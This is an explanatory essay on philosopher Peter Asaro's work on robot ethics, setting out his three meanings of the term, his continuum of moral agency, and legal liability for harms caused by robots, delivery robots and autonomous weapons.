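# Peter Asaro on robot ethics and legal responsibility for robots

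## The three meanings of robot ethics

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people ought to build and use robots, how robots ought to behave, and whether anyone could owe a robot anything. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, has written on it since the mid-2000s, and much of his writing concerns the practical problem of who is responsible when a robot hurts somebody. He started from liability, the legal rules about who is responsible for a harm, while other philosophers started from theories of morality or of mind. His legal approach is the main reason to read him now that machines drive cars and deliver meals in public.

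Asaro has master's degrees in philosophy and computer science from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, according to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). He also earned his doctorate there, in a program in the history, philosophy and sociology of science. He helped design the natural-language interface of Wolfram|Alpha, a question-answering engine. The New School's profile, *Peter Asaro*, lists him as Professor of Media Studies and as a co-founder and co-chair of ICRAC, where he works on arms control for autonomous weapons.

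Four of Asaro's texts matter here. The earliest, *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006), is an eight-page article in the *Ethics in Robotics* issue of the International Review of Information Ethics. He wrote "Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective" (2007) for a workshop on roboethics at a large robotics conference. "A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn" is a chapter in the MIT Press volume *Robot Ethics*. Lin, one of the book's editors, announced its release in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*. The book is dated 2012 but came out in December 2011, so many people, including Asaro, cite the chapter as 2011. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016), he uses "liability problem" to mean the difficulty of holding people legally liable for machines that act more and more on their own.

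The field was very young when Asaro entered it. According to Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, the word "roboethics" was officially launched at a symposium in Sanremo, Italy, in early 2004. A year later EURON, the European robotics research network, funded a project to map the ethical issues of the coming decade. Its participants chose to study the ethics of the humans who design, make and use robots, and set aside robot consciousness, dignity and rights as premature. In the same journal issue as *Roboethics*, however, Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argued that some robots could be real moral agents without being persons, while Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini asked who is liable when a robot that learns from experience causes damage. Other articles in the issue discussed Japanese manga and Sony's robot dog. In the spring of 2007 the philosopher James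 Moor still thought it worth defending the claim that robot ethics was a legitimate field, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007).

### Three subjects under one name

Many people used the phrase "ethics in robotics," but it was not always clear that they meant the same thing. Asaro distinguishes three meanings.

Robot ethics can mean the ethics built into robots: the rules, values or reasoning a machine uses to choose what to do. Asaro opens with a problem of this kind, in which two people give a robot conflicting orders. Should it obey whoever owns it, whoever is more powerful, or whoever makes the more ethical request? A human in that position chooses how to decide, but a robot's designer has to make that choice for it. Asaro also includes under this meaning the theoretical question of whether a robot could ever be a true ethical agent.

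A current example is the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Most of these models have no body, but Asaro's 2006 paper is about "robots, and other autonomous technologies", and by 2016 he was writing about software agents and robots together.

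The phrase can also mean the ethics of the people who design and use robots. In this sense, the humans are the ethical agents and act through the robot. China's science ministry issued guidelines of this kind on November 30, 2026. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), developers should clearly mark robots as robots, let people suspend or terminate their operation, and guard against emotional manipulation of users who are children, elderly or disabled. Liu Yin (刘垠, 2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, adds that developers may not optimize robots for these users to increase length of use or emotional attachment.

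Finally, robot ethics can mean the ethics of how people treat robots. Delivery robots have made this an everyday matter in the United States, where people in several cities have kicked, beaten and defaced them, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026). Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, describes gentler resistance by Carolyn Marvin, aged 78, who made a habit of standing in front of delivery robots she met in Philadelphia and intends to continue.

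That version comes from the paper's abstract. In the body, Asaro defines the last category more broadly, as the ethical relationships between humans and robots in general. This includes whether it is ethical to create artificial moral agents or robot soldiers at all, and how robots should treat people. Some of this overlaps with the ethics of designers. The broader definition does little harm, since Asaro does not want to keep the categories apart, but it matters which version the reader has in mind when he later says that they are all the same question.

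Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, uses only two categories, thinking ethically about robots and trying to make robots think ethically, and complains that the debate sometimes blurs them. Asaro's division shows that the first category covers two rather different subjects, how people use robots and how they treat them.

### One question about responsibility

Asaro holds that the three meanings are aspects of the more basic question of how to distribute moral responsibility in settings that involve robots, and how to regulate the behavior of people and robots there. He reasons that a robot is best seen as part of a socio-technical system, in which people, institutions and machines act and cause harm together. He borrows an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who responds to the American gun lobby's claim that people, not guns, kill people. Latour argues that people and guns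 do the killing together, and that any account that leaves out either one is false.

Asaro gives the example of a self-driving car. Its designers can build it to obey traffic law, but it might still carry a fugitive across a state line, which is a crime, or contain a part that infringes a patent. Nobody would blame the car, because it has no knowledge of fugitives or patents. Anyone who could be held responsible would be among its designers, manufacturers and users, and studying the ethics of the driving software alone would leave them out.

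The Chinese guidelines support Asaro's view fairly well. Under them, a robot must not hide that it is a robot. This is both ethics built into a machine and a rule of conduct for engineers, because an engineer obeys the rule by making the robot behave in a certain way. Li Tao of Nankai University, one of the experts Liu interviewed, reads the guidelines as making humans ultimately responsible, with records kept throughout development, in response to public worry about who is responsible when a robot makes a mistake.

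### The hospital robot

The 2006 paper's best argument for treating built-in ethics as a matter of human responsibility is a short example. Asaro imagines a hospital robot that dispenses drugs. On an ordinary day it can serve patients in the order they arrive, but during an epidemic, when certain drugs run low, the hospital may want it to weigh patients' needs against each other.

In an invented example, a robot has ten doses of a drug left and thirty patients who need one. If it goes by order of arrival, a patient with a mild infection who came early gets a dose while a dying patient who came late gets none. If it ranks by severity, the sickest ten get the drug, though some of them will die anyway. If it ranks by the chance that a dose will save a life, some of the very sickest get nothing. Reasonable people disagree about which of these rules is fair, and engineering skill can't settle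 the question, but the robot has to be programmed with one of them.

A person or a committee chose the rule that the robot follows. Asaro argues that building an established policy into a robot repeats the moral judgment in that policy and enforces it through the machine. A hospital therefore can't answer a family's objection just by saying that the robot decided, any more than by saying that it was following policy. The patient's family can treat the robot's rule like any other hospital rule. They can ask who adopted it, argue that it is unfair, and hold the hospital and the manufacturer to account.

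This argument correctly shows that the policy has an author, but not that outsiders can find out what the policy is. OpenAI publishes its Spec, which lets outsiders criticize it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected that the company had removed a section on loving humanity under the heading of retired style guidance, and that it had demoted a rule about side effects to a level where users can override it. Asaro had this kind of challenge in mind, and it was possible because Mowshowitz could compare the old text with the new. A hospital, by contrast, might never show patients its ranking rule. Publication also reveals less about a trained model than about a dispensing robot with an explicit rule. The robot does what the rule says, while the model may not always match the published document, which describes the behavior the company is aiming for.

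The comparison with policy also explains how people can lose hold of responsibility, which Asaro sees as a danger. Institutions adopt policies partly to shield their staff from the moral weight of individual decisions. A nurse who is "following the rules" can deflect an angry relative and avoid asking herself whether the rule is right in this case. A robot that applies the rule takes her one step further from the decision.

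### Harm first, moral status second

Asaro argues that a robot ethic should primarily prevent robots and other autonomous technologies from doing harm. Resolving the moral status of robots, human moral dilemmas, or disputes between moral theories is secondary. His other practical aim is to stop people from unjustly escaping responsibility for what they do through robots. He worries that people will be strongly tempted to declare robots moral agents too early, because doing so would let humans avoid responsibility.

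The case for this order is mostly one of urgency. Hospitals, armies and police forces were already using robotic systems in 2006, and philosophers had not agreed on a theory of morality in well over two thousand years. If safety had to wait for them, it would wait a long time. (Asaro's preference for law over moral theory as a starting point rests partly on the same thought.)

Still, the two halves are harder to separate than the ranking suggests. Asaro's list of harms to prevent includes harm by robots "to themselves", as well as to people, their feelings, property and the environment. When a robot drives down a flight of stairs, its owner loses money, but whether the robot loses anything depends on its moral status, which the ranking puts later. Asaro also writes that people would be wise to make sure robots do not acquire the characteristics of full moral agents before society is ready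 to acknowledge them. That seems sensible, but it requires some idea of which characteristics those are. The ranking looks sound as a rule for dividing up effort in 2006, but weaker as a claim that the question of status can wait.

### Can anyone owe a duty to a robot?

The claim about a single underlying question is also hardest to defend in the ethics of how people treat robots. It works for the delivery robots. Someone who smashes one wrongs the company that owns it and the customer waiting for dinner. Someone who objects to the robots may say that the company has wronged pedestrians by filling the pavement with them. Every party with a complaint is human, and sorting out the complaints means distributing responsibility among people.

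But if a robot could suffer, or had other interests, kicking it would be wrong because of what it does to the robot, even if the owner gave permission and nobody else ever knew. People would then owe the robot a duty not to kick it. Asking who is responsible will identify who broke that duty, but it won't settle whether the duty exists, which is what people disagree about.

In another version of *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro asks whether there might be duties towards robots, and whether robots will have rights that humans ought to respect. He fits these into the scheme by tying rights to agency. A fully autonomous moral agent would be responsible for its actions and would also have rights to life and liberty, so a robot would gain responsibility and rights together as it developed.

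The problem is that a being's responsibility does not determine what others owe it, even in the case of children, which Asaro uses to explain partial agency. Society does not hold a small child fully responsible or let her sign a contract, but adults do not owe her less as a result. If anything, they owe her more. Philosophers call a being that can do right or wrong a moral agent, and a being that others can wrong a moral patient. The distinction was available in 2006. Veruggio and Operto, summarizing the philosopher Luciano Floridi, describe artificial agents as possible moral patients as well as possible moral agents. A robot might be a moral patient long before it became a moral agent, or without ever becoming one.

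One can partly defend Asaro's claim by appealing to its other half, which is about regulating the behavior of people and robots. A law against cruelty to robots would regulate behavior, and a legislature could pass it for the sake of people who own robots or are fond of them. The framework would then cover the law, but not the reason some people would give for it, that cruelty wrongs the robot itself. So the reduction seems to hold only for robots that cannot be wronged, which is probably how Asaro saw the robots of 2006.

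### Some legal terms

Asaro's later papers require some knowledge of civil and criminal law. Civil law deals with disputes between private parties. If a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her leg, for example, she can sue the company that operates it for money to cover her losses. If the company's managers knew that the brakes had failed and sent the robot out anyway, the state might also prosecute them under criminal law, and a conviction could bring a fine or prison. One accident can lead to both kinds of case, or to neither.

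A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. Carelessly injuring a pedestrian is a standard example. In 2006 Asaro treats "civil law" and "torts" as two names for one thing, which is a little loose, since civil law also covers contracts and property. In 2016 he writes more carefully of civil liability as primarily tort. (Lawyers also use "civil law" for the code-based legal systems of continental Europe, a separate sense that plays no part in his argument.)

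Liability means being legally answerable for a harm, through compensation or punishment. It differs from causing the harm, as the robot did, and from moral blame, which an engineer might deserve even if no court would hold her liable. Asaro therefore pairs the liability problem with a "responsibility problem" of how to ensure that people take moral responsibility for the technologies they make and use. Criminal liability is usually harder to establish than civil liability. The AI and Robot Law Research Centre's *Criminal liability*, from the University of Würzburg in Germany, points out that criminal law lacks the shortcuts available to an injured person in a civil case, such as strict liability, which does not require her to prove fault.

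A legal person is any entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. A corporation, for example, can own a building, sign a contract and pay damages, although it has no body and, on most views, no mind. The delivery robot is not a legal person. It owns nothing and no court can order it to pay, so the pedestrian with the broken leg has to find a person or a company to sue.

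## Degrees of moral agency, and why Asaro starts from law

The delivery robot that broke the pedestrian's leg caused her injury, even though she can't sue it. Asaro calls anything that brings about effects a causal agent, which includes every robot and also a falling branch. A moral agent chooses its actions by some system of ethics, and others can hold it responsible for them. Someone who chooses badly, breaks her own principles or follows a bad ethical system is immoral, but still a moral agent. Asaro calls an agent amoral if it doesn't choose its actions, or chooses them without an ethical system.

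Asaro argues that society already recognizes cases between things and full moral agents, such as children, who can't buy tobacco or alcohol or drive a car. He therefore proposes a continuum from amorality to fully autonomous morality, along which robots might move gradually as their abilities grow.

### From tools to moral agents

The continuum begins with amoral tools, such as guns and cars, which act as extensions of the people who use them. A robot vacuum cleaner also belongs here. It might suck up an earring or trip someone, and engineers should design it to avoid such accidents, but the ethical questions are all about the people who make and use it.

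Robots with moral significance make decisions that matter morally, even if they use no moral reasoning to make them. A hospital with one dose of a drug left could roll dice or let a machine choose which patient gets it, and the choice would matter morally either way. In the interview *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro (2010) recalls that Patriot air-defense systems in automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 in 2003 after misidentifying them as enemy missiles. The crews' lives depended on the system's output, even though it did not factor them into its decisions.

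A robot with moral intelligence has some ethical reasoning built in, which might assign values to outcomes or apply principles. In the interview, Asaro discusses one such design, the roboticist Ron Arkin's "ethical governor." It predicts the consequences of a weapon's planned action, compares them with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the action if it would wrongly kill someone.

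With dynamic moral intelligence, a robot could also learn new ethical lessons or even develop its own ethical system. Asaro thought a rudimentary version was possible with 2006 technology. A present-day chatbot is a partial example. Its developers train it on judgments about good and bad answers instead of writing every rule, but most of that learning ends before release. In Stanford CIS's *Navy looking at teaching robots how to behave* (2016), Asaro questions whether "looking at a bunch of different examples" would teach a robotic weapon what it needs to know before it kills someone.

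Full moral agency might require consciousness, self-awareness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and the ability to question one's own ethical system. Sullins reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a machine like HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could be guilty of murder if it had, among other things, beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Dennett did not think such machines existed, but he saw no reason why they never could. Asaro adds that robots might one day demand rights, whether or not human theories of agency imply that they deserve them.

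### Is it one scale?

A continuum should measure one thing, but Asaro's steps seem to measure several. Moral significance depends on the stakes of a decision, moral intelligence on how the machine reaches it, and dynamic moral intelligence on whether the machine learns. These can vary independently. If a hospital refills a vending machine with morphine instead of chocolate, the machine moves up a step without any change to its parts. A household robot could apply ethical principles with great care when deciding whether to interrupt a conversation, where almost nothing is at stake. And a robot that learns from cruel owners may become worse.

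The step to moral significance also conflicts with Asaro's own definitions. A machine that picks patients at random employs no ethical system, so it is amoral, yet he describes this step as a simplistic kind of moral agency. In 2006 he explained that this step depends on the importance of the choice, not the morality of the decider. His revised version of the paper says nearly the opposite, that morality depends on the decision-maker and not on outcomes, and notes that nobody considers a hurricane a moral agent when it kills people. The revision is an improvement, but it removes the reason for counting moral significance as a kind of agency. Asaro himself says that the robot differs from the hurricane because it has designers and users with responsibilities of their own.

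The comparison with children has a similar weakness. A child's understanding, self-control and foresight usually grow together, so a legislature can use her age as a rough measure of all three. A robot's abilities need not develop together or in any particular order, so it is probably better to think of several scales, with a given robot high on one and low on another. This does not undermine Asaro's more modest claim that there are more possibilities than mere tools and full moral agents, and his legal argument depends only on that claim.

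James Moor's classification avoids some of the trouble because he does not present its categories as stages that robots pass through. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor calls anything whose actions have ethical consequences an ethical impact agent. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of child riders. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, like a cockpit alarm that warns of the ground or a cash machine that pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can process ethical information about many situations and find a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. In his 2007 article, Moor adds that one agent can be of several kinds at once,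 and that the line between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree.

Moor treats training a neural network and ordinary programming as two ways for a machine to acquire ethical knowledge, and he has no separate category for machines that learn. That seems right, and Asaro partly agrees, since he describes dynamic moral intelligence as just a more sophisticated type of moral intelligence.

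Moor's description of explicit ethical robots as futuristic has aged. He proposed testing a machine's competence by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its reasons with those of good human decision-makers. Chatbots now produce such justifications on request, so people can run his test, at least on software. Passing the test would not always be reason enough to let a machine decide. Moor notes that a robot might be competent to choose a person's next meal while she still reasonably prefers to choose it herself.

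Sullins goes further than Moor and claims that a robot can be a real moral agent without being a person. He says a robot is a moral agent if it meets three conditions. The first is that it is autonomous, in the engineer's sense that nobody else directly controls it. The second is that its behavior is so complex that observers have to explain it by some intention to do good or harm. The third is that its behavior makes sense only if we assume it has a responsibility to someone, as when a robot nurse acts as though it believed it must care for its patients. The robot's beliefs can be merely apparent. Sullins compares such a robot to a guide dog, which people praise along with its trainer, although nobody thinks a dog is a person.

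Selmer Bringsjord holds that robots can never be moral agents because they lack a will of their own. His laboratory programmed a robot called PERI to either hold a globe or drop it, where dropping it stood for doing wrong. Whatever PERI did came from its program or from a random factor, if the programmers added one. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry program people too, so Bringsjord's standard would disqualify everyone.

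This is a good reply to anyone who demands a will free of all causes. It does less to show that Sullins's tests are sufficient, because two of them depend on how observers need to describe a machine, and people readily attribute intentions to machines such as chatbots. A robot nurse could pass all three tests even if a patient's family had no way to punish it or get compensation from it, and being open to responsibility is half of Asaro's definition. Sullins and Asaro agree more about machines that already exist. Sullins compares robots in police work and war to guard dogs, and assigns most of the blame for what they do to their owners and operators.

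### The risk in calling robots moral agents too early

The 2010 interview contains a clear example of the evasion that Asaro warned about. Suppose officers send autonomous robots to destroy a building and accept responsibility for the result, as they would if they had fired a missile. If the building turns out to be a school, they are still responsible, and the use of robots makes little difference. The problem arises if they escape blame because they relied on a safety mechanism that should have stopped the robots from killing children. This can happen even if they don't believe the robot is a person, as long as they and whoever judges them treat its decision as the point where their own responsibility ends.

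One can object that giving a robot some responsibility need not take any from its owner. Sullins places robots in a community of agents that also includes their programmers, builders and users. Criminal law already works this way among humans. Under the *General Principles of Criminal Law* in the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a person who commits a crime through somebody else is liable whether or not that other person is.

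So the warning is better read as a prediction about how people will behave than as a point of logic. Asaro supports it mainly by analogy with the way staff hide behind institutional rules, and he offers no cases in which someone escaped blame by calling a robot a moral agent. The prediction is still plausible, because defendants have an incentive to shift blame onto a machine. Wrongly dismissing the warning would also do more harm than wrongly heeding it, because if a court assigns part of the blame to a robot that can't pay or be punished, the victim loses that share of the compensation.

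### Against the general-purpose moral machine

The same practical outlook explains Asaro's disagreement with Colin Allen and his colleagues, who were trying to work out how to build an artificial moral agent. By Asaro's account, Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser fell into well-worn philosophical habits in their 2000 paper and ended up with a "moral Turing Test," which judges a machine by whether its moral behavior is distinguishable from a human's. He grants that Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach acknowledged the misstep in a 2005 paper. They surveyed top-down methods, which start from ethical principles, and bottom-up methods, which start from training in ethical behavior, and favored combining the two.

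Asaro's remaining complaint is that the later paper treats the artificial moral agent as an engineering problem on its own, as if the goal were a general-purpose moral reasoner. He thinks this goal is so abstract that nobody knows where to begin, and researchers drift back to debates about moral theories and disembodied minds. He would start from a particular job and the harm a robot could do in it. MacIntosh partly supports this approach by pointing to the division of labor among people. Judges, legislators and police officers each make different decisions, and a private has fewer responsibilities than a corporal. Since no person has to master all of morality, a robot doesn't have to either, and it need not pass a moral Turing test.

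But jobs don't have precise limits. Asaro's self-driving car may carry a fugitive, and he leaves such matters to the humans around the car. That works well enough for driving, but less well for a chatbot, which may get questions about medication, debt and a family quarrel in one afternoon. Asaro expected machines to do moral reasoning only in limited domains, but companies have since built general-purpose systems that hundreds of millions of people use. Allen and colleagues' question seems more relevant now than it did in 2006, although Asaro may still be right that it is a poor place to start.

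### The argument for law

Asaro prefers to start from legal responsibility. His first premise, which he credits to Allen's 2000 paper, is that philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory and that people in general share only a few moral norms. People who disagree about theory often agree about cases, as when a utilitarian and a Kantian both want the hospital's dispensing robot not to poison anyone. Asaro can accept this, because he doesn't need help with the easy cases. When patients compete for a scarce drug, the theories give different answers, and somebody still has to decide.

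Courts constantly make decisions of this sort. Judges differ, but Asaro thinks the legal system "ultimately tends to do a pretty good job" of settling who is responsible. He gives no evidence for this, and the process can take years. When Communications of the ACM asked him about drivers who override a self-driving car, he called it a very fuzzy area and said the answers would come from court cases, which mostly begin after somebody has been hurt.

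A more serious objection is that lawful conduct can be wrong. Asaro gives an example in the 2010 interview: killing retreating soldiers just before a certain victory is legal under international law, though people generally view it as immoral. A robot that followed the law perfectly could shoot them. Asaro would answer that he never equated legal with moral responsibility and proposed the law only as a starting point. People can criticize a bad law just as they can criticize a hospital's policy, but they will need moral arguments to do it, so moral theory is still needed where the law is bad. Asaro can accept this, provided that engineers don't have to wait for the theory before they start.

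He also predicts that legal requirements will be the first thing to compel engineers to build ethical robots, so the law will shape the technology whatever philosophers think. This is a claim about what engineers can expect, not what they ought to do, and it may be wrong. OpenAI published its Model Spec without a court ordering it to, and Asaro himself writes in his conclusion that engineers will probably build ethics into robots because of social pressure. He could answer that no manufacturer can opt out of liability. In Stanford CIS's *Legal Issues with Robots*, he says that existing product liability law mostly applies to robots as it always has.

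Finally, Asaro argues that lawyers already know how to handle partial agents and shared responsibility, because they have rules for children, employers and employees, and corporations. This is the most useful of his premises and also the most doubtful, because the partial agents in these examples are all legal persons. A judge can hold a fifteen-year-old partly responsible because the teenager can bear that share, but if she assigned a third of the blame to a robot, nobody would bear that third unless a human took it over.

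Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar, accepts Asaro's starting point but thinks the law itself will have to change. He considers a proposal to treat robots like slaves in ancient Rome, who had no rights or duties of their own but could make decisions that affected their masters' rights. He finds the analogy flawed, but thinks it rightly draws attention to responsibility for others' behavior. He argues that robots require a new form of this responsibility, and that lawyers should use current work in ethics to rethink the traditional framework. Asaro had moved some way towards this view by 2016, when he doubted that existing liability law was adequate. The law may still be the right place to begin, but Asaro's 2006 paper makes it sound more complete than it is.

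### The robot soldier

Asaro expected robot soldiers to bring robot ethics into public debate, and they are the hardest case for his approach. Armies most want to replace soldiers in city fighting, where the danger is high and civilians live among the enemy. A soldier there may have to distinguish an organized fighter from a frightened man defending his family, which takes knowledge of language and culture as well as a moral sense. Arkin hoped to build the rules of engagement into the machine. Asaro replied that the rules are sometimes vague or inconsistent, and that engineers would build in their own interpretation of them, made in advance.

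The military at least seems to have clear rules about responsibility. Commanders issue orders and soldiers carry them out. Asaro writes that high-ranking commanders are usually the ones who answer for war crimes, while the soldiers are "not held responsible" because they were simply following orders. He says this is why armed forces have tried to keep "humans-in-the-loop," meaning that a responsible person decides what to fire at and when. The passage is unchanged in his revised version.

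It is wrong as a statement of law. Under Principle IV of the Nuremberg principles, which the UN's International Law Commission formulated in 1950, a superior's order does not relieve a person of responsibility if a moral choice was in fact possible for him. Cassese writes in *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law* that the condition about moral choice comes from the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment. The test is strict. According to a war crimes judgment in the Mazal Library, a subordinate who kills someone he knows to be innocent has no adequate excuse if refusing would have risked only a few days of confinement.

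Article 33 of the Rome Statute is only slightly more lenient. A soldier can escape responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. Walker-Munro explains that soldiers may presume an order is lawful if nothing about it is clearly illegal, but may have a "duty to disobey" when they have good reason to believe it is unlawful. Asaro may have meant only that prosecutors tend to pursue leaders, but a soldier who shoots prisoners on command still commits a crime.

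The correction makes the robot soldier more worrying, because replacing soldiers with robots would remove people who are responsible for obeying criminal orders. Each soldier is a second person, besides the commander, who ought to refuse an obviously criminal order and whom a court can punish for carrying it out. An ethical governor might replace the refusal by blocking the shot, but it can't replace the soldier as a defendant. The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, and Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concludes that autonomous weapons cannot stand in for responsible humans in any legal proceeding.

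The missing responsibility doesn't automatically pass up to the commander either. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and an officer who sent out a robot in good faith may have had neither. A commander can also be liable for crimes by forces under his control that he should have known about and failed to prevent. But that rule applies only if the forces committed a crime, and a machine without intentions arguably can't. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow considers the designers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and concludes that none of them can satisfactorily be held responsible for a robot's war crime. He believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible, so he objects to using such weapons at all.

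*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) takes the more relaxed view that robots can only malfunction or make mistakes, and that responsibility belongs to the system as a whole. This is close to Asaro's idea of a socio-technical system, but no prosecutor can put a whole system on trial, so somebody has to divide the responsibility among the people in it. Still, the law of superior orders gives Asaro's general approach some support, because courts have already had to deal with people who say they were only following the rules, and in the worst cases they reject the excuse.

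Asaro later campaigned against autonomous weapons through ICRAC. In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* (2012), he calls for a treaty that would forbid letting a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has judged that particular use of force morally and legally legitimate.

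## Who pays when a robot causes harm

In 2007 Asaro wrote, in a passage that Pagallo quotes, that the law "provides a system for understanding agency and responsibility." The pedestrian with the broken leg can use that system to seek compensation. Suppose she lost $100,000, a small restaurant owns the delivery robot, and a separate company made it. Nobody was steering the robot or told it to hit her. Whether she gets her money depends on which legal rule she uses, because the rules differ a good deal in what she has to prove.

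### The maker

Product liability is the duty of a maker or seller to compensate people harmed by a defective product. Rachum-Twaig's *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020) explains that American law recognizes three kinds of defect. A robot has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its specifications, for example because a worker fitted one brake wrongly, and the maker is then liable however careful it was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, for example when the whole model has weak brakes. The third kind is a failure to warn, for example when the maker could foresee that the robot would see badly in heavy rain but left this out of the manual.

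Courts often decide design cases by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a better sensor costs $60 per robot, and without it one robot in a thousand will break somebody's leg, causing $100,000 in harm. The expected harm is $100 per robot, so leaving the sensor out is unreasonable. If only one robot in five thousand would hurt anyone, the expected harm falls to $20 and the maker can defend its design.

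The comparison requires an estimate of the risk, so it depends heavily on what the manufacturer could foresee. According to Asaro, courts look at whether the manufacturer knew of the problem, whether a reasonable person should have foreseen it, and whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. If none of these is true, the pedestrian will probably lose a design case.

### The owner, and the robot on a frolic

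She could also sue the restaurant. If it skipped the robot's maintenance, she can recover for negligence. If it did nothing wrong, she has to rely on vicarious liability, which holds one party responsible for what another did. The usual example is an employer's liability for its employees.

In law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, as an employee does for an employer. Chinen (2016), in *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility*, notes that a self-driving car is not very different from a human chauffeur, so its owner might be liable as the principal for harm the car causes while driving him. A restaurant whose robot is delivering noodles is in much the same position.

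Applying agency law to a robot stretches the doctrine. Rachum-Twaig points out that agency begins when a principal shows that it wants someone to act for it and the agent consents, and that an employee is an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. He doubts that anyone has this kind of control over a machine that behaves unpredictably. But he accepts that a diner using a robot to serve drinks may well be the robot's principal when the robot hurts a customer, and the restaurant is much like that diner.

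Asaro explained in 2016, citing his own chapter "A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn," that an employer's liability also has a limit. If an employee on a routine delivery drives the company truck into a parked car, the employer pays. If the employee hits the car while using the truck to visit a friend, which lawyers call a frolic, the employee is liable instead of the employer.

Now suppose the robot has learned that a certain park has few obstacles, goes there with nothing to deliver, and knocks the pedestrian down. If a court applied the frolic rule, the restaurant would not have to pay. The liability would pass to the employee, which here is the robot, and the robot can't pay. Asaro doesn't state this result, but it follows from his comparison.

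A court might not apply the rule this way, because a frolic is an employee's personal errand and a delivery robot has no personal errands. A judge could just as well decide that a robot in the park is a delivery robot that has malfunctioned. Under a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it. If it malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated, the legal consequences for that person are the same as with any other instrument. Even if the restaurant escaped liability, the pedestrian could still sue the maker over the robot's wandering off. The frolic rule would therefore leave her with nobody to hold liable only if all her other claims failed too.

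### Tigers, deep pockets and insurance

Under strict liability, a pedestrian injured by a restaurant's delivery robot would not have to prove that the restaurant was at fault. The keeper of a tiger pays for any harm it does, however good the cage was, because everyone expects an escaped tiger to hurt people. Domesticated animals normally come under ordinary liability. Asaro discusses a proposal to treat robots the same way, with some advanced machines counting as wild animals and others as domesticated. If the delivery robot counted as wild, the restaurant would owe $100,000 once the pedestrian proved that the robot broke her leg.

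Asaro asks how anyone would determine that a machine is domesticated and will stay that way. The person held liable may not know how much the machine can change itself. Existing American law offers little help, because strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities depends on six factors, most of which don't fit robots. Rachum-Twaig expects robots to be common, valuable to society, and less likely to cause harm than machines that people operate.

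Joint and several liability lets a victim collect all her damages from any one of the parties at fault, which matters when the party most at fault has no money. Suppose a court finds the restaurant 80% at fault for ignoring repeated warnings about the brakes, and the maker 20% at fault for designing them badly. The restaurant is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the pedestrian gets only $20,000 of her $100,000 in damages, all of it from the maker. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from the maker. The maker then has an $80,000 claim against the restaurant, but the restaurant has no money to pay it.

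Asaro thinks this works well when a large company or a government can pay. But a maker that may have to pay for its customers' mistakes will try to stop them from modifying its robots. Hobbyists and open-source developers, who share designs for others to alter, couldn't compensate many victims anyway. Diana Cooper, a lawyer, told Communications of the ACM that someone who supplies an open component can't warn buyers about a finished product that nobody has designed yet, and can't plead misuse, because people are meant to modify the component. Cooper and the legal scholar Ryan Calo have suggested licenses that forbid harmful uses and protect the developer from claims if a user breaks the terms.

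The last of these options is to pool the risk. If one robot in a thousand causes a $100,000 injury each year, every owner can pay about $100 a year, plus the insurer's costs, into a fund that compensates the victims. Asaro objects that actuaries need to be able to work out how often robots cause injuries. He thinks this will probably require making the machines themselves predictable, and that even then insurance may not cope with catastrophic risks. Rachum-Twaig adds that a compulsory no-fault scheme would be hard to run across borders, when the manufacturer might be American, the operator British and the user Japanese. He thinks it could work for self-driving cars, and for medical robots in countries with compulsory health insurance.

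### The liability problem

Asaro concluded in 2016 that traditional approaches to liability are inadequate for autonomous machines because of a combination of two facts.

The first is that learning machines are unpredictable. Asaro grants that engineers can test what a machine has learned before they release it, much as they test any other product. But if it keeps learning afterwards, its behavior comes to depend on data that its designers have never seen and can't control.

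Second, these machines act without being legal agents. (In this paper, a legal agent is a party the law can hold liable, not someone who acts for a principal.) Ordinary products also surprise their makers, but usually because of something a person did. If someone uses a hammer as a weapon, that person is liable. A car owner has to replace worn brake pads and a mechanic has to do the job properly, while the manufacturer only has to tell owners what service the car needs. When a learning robot does something unexpected, the cause may be its data, and unless somebody tampered with the data, nobody is in the position of the person who used the hammer.

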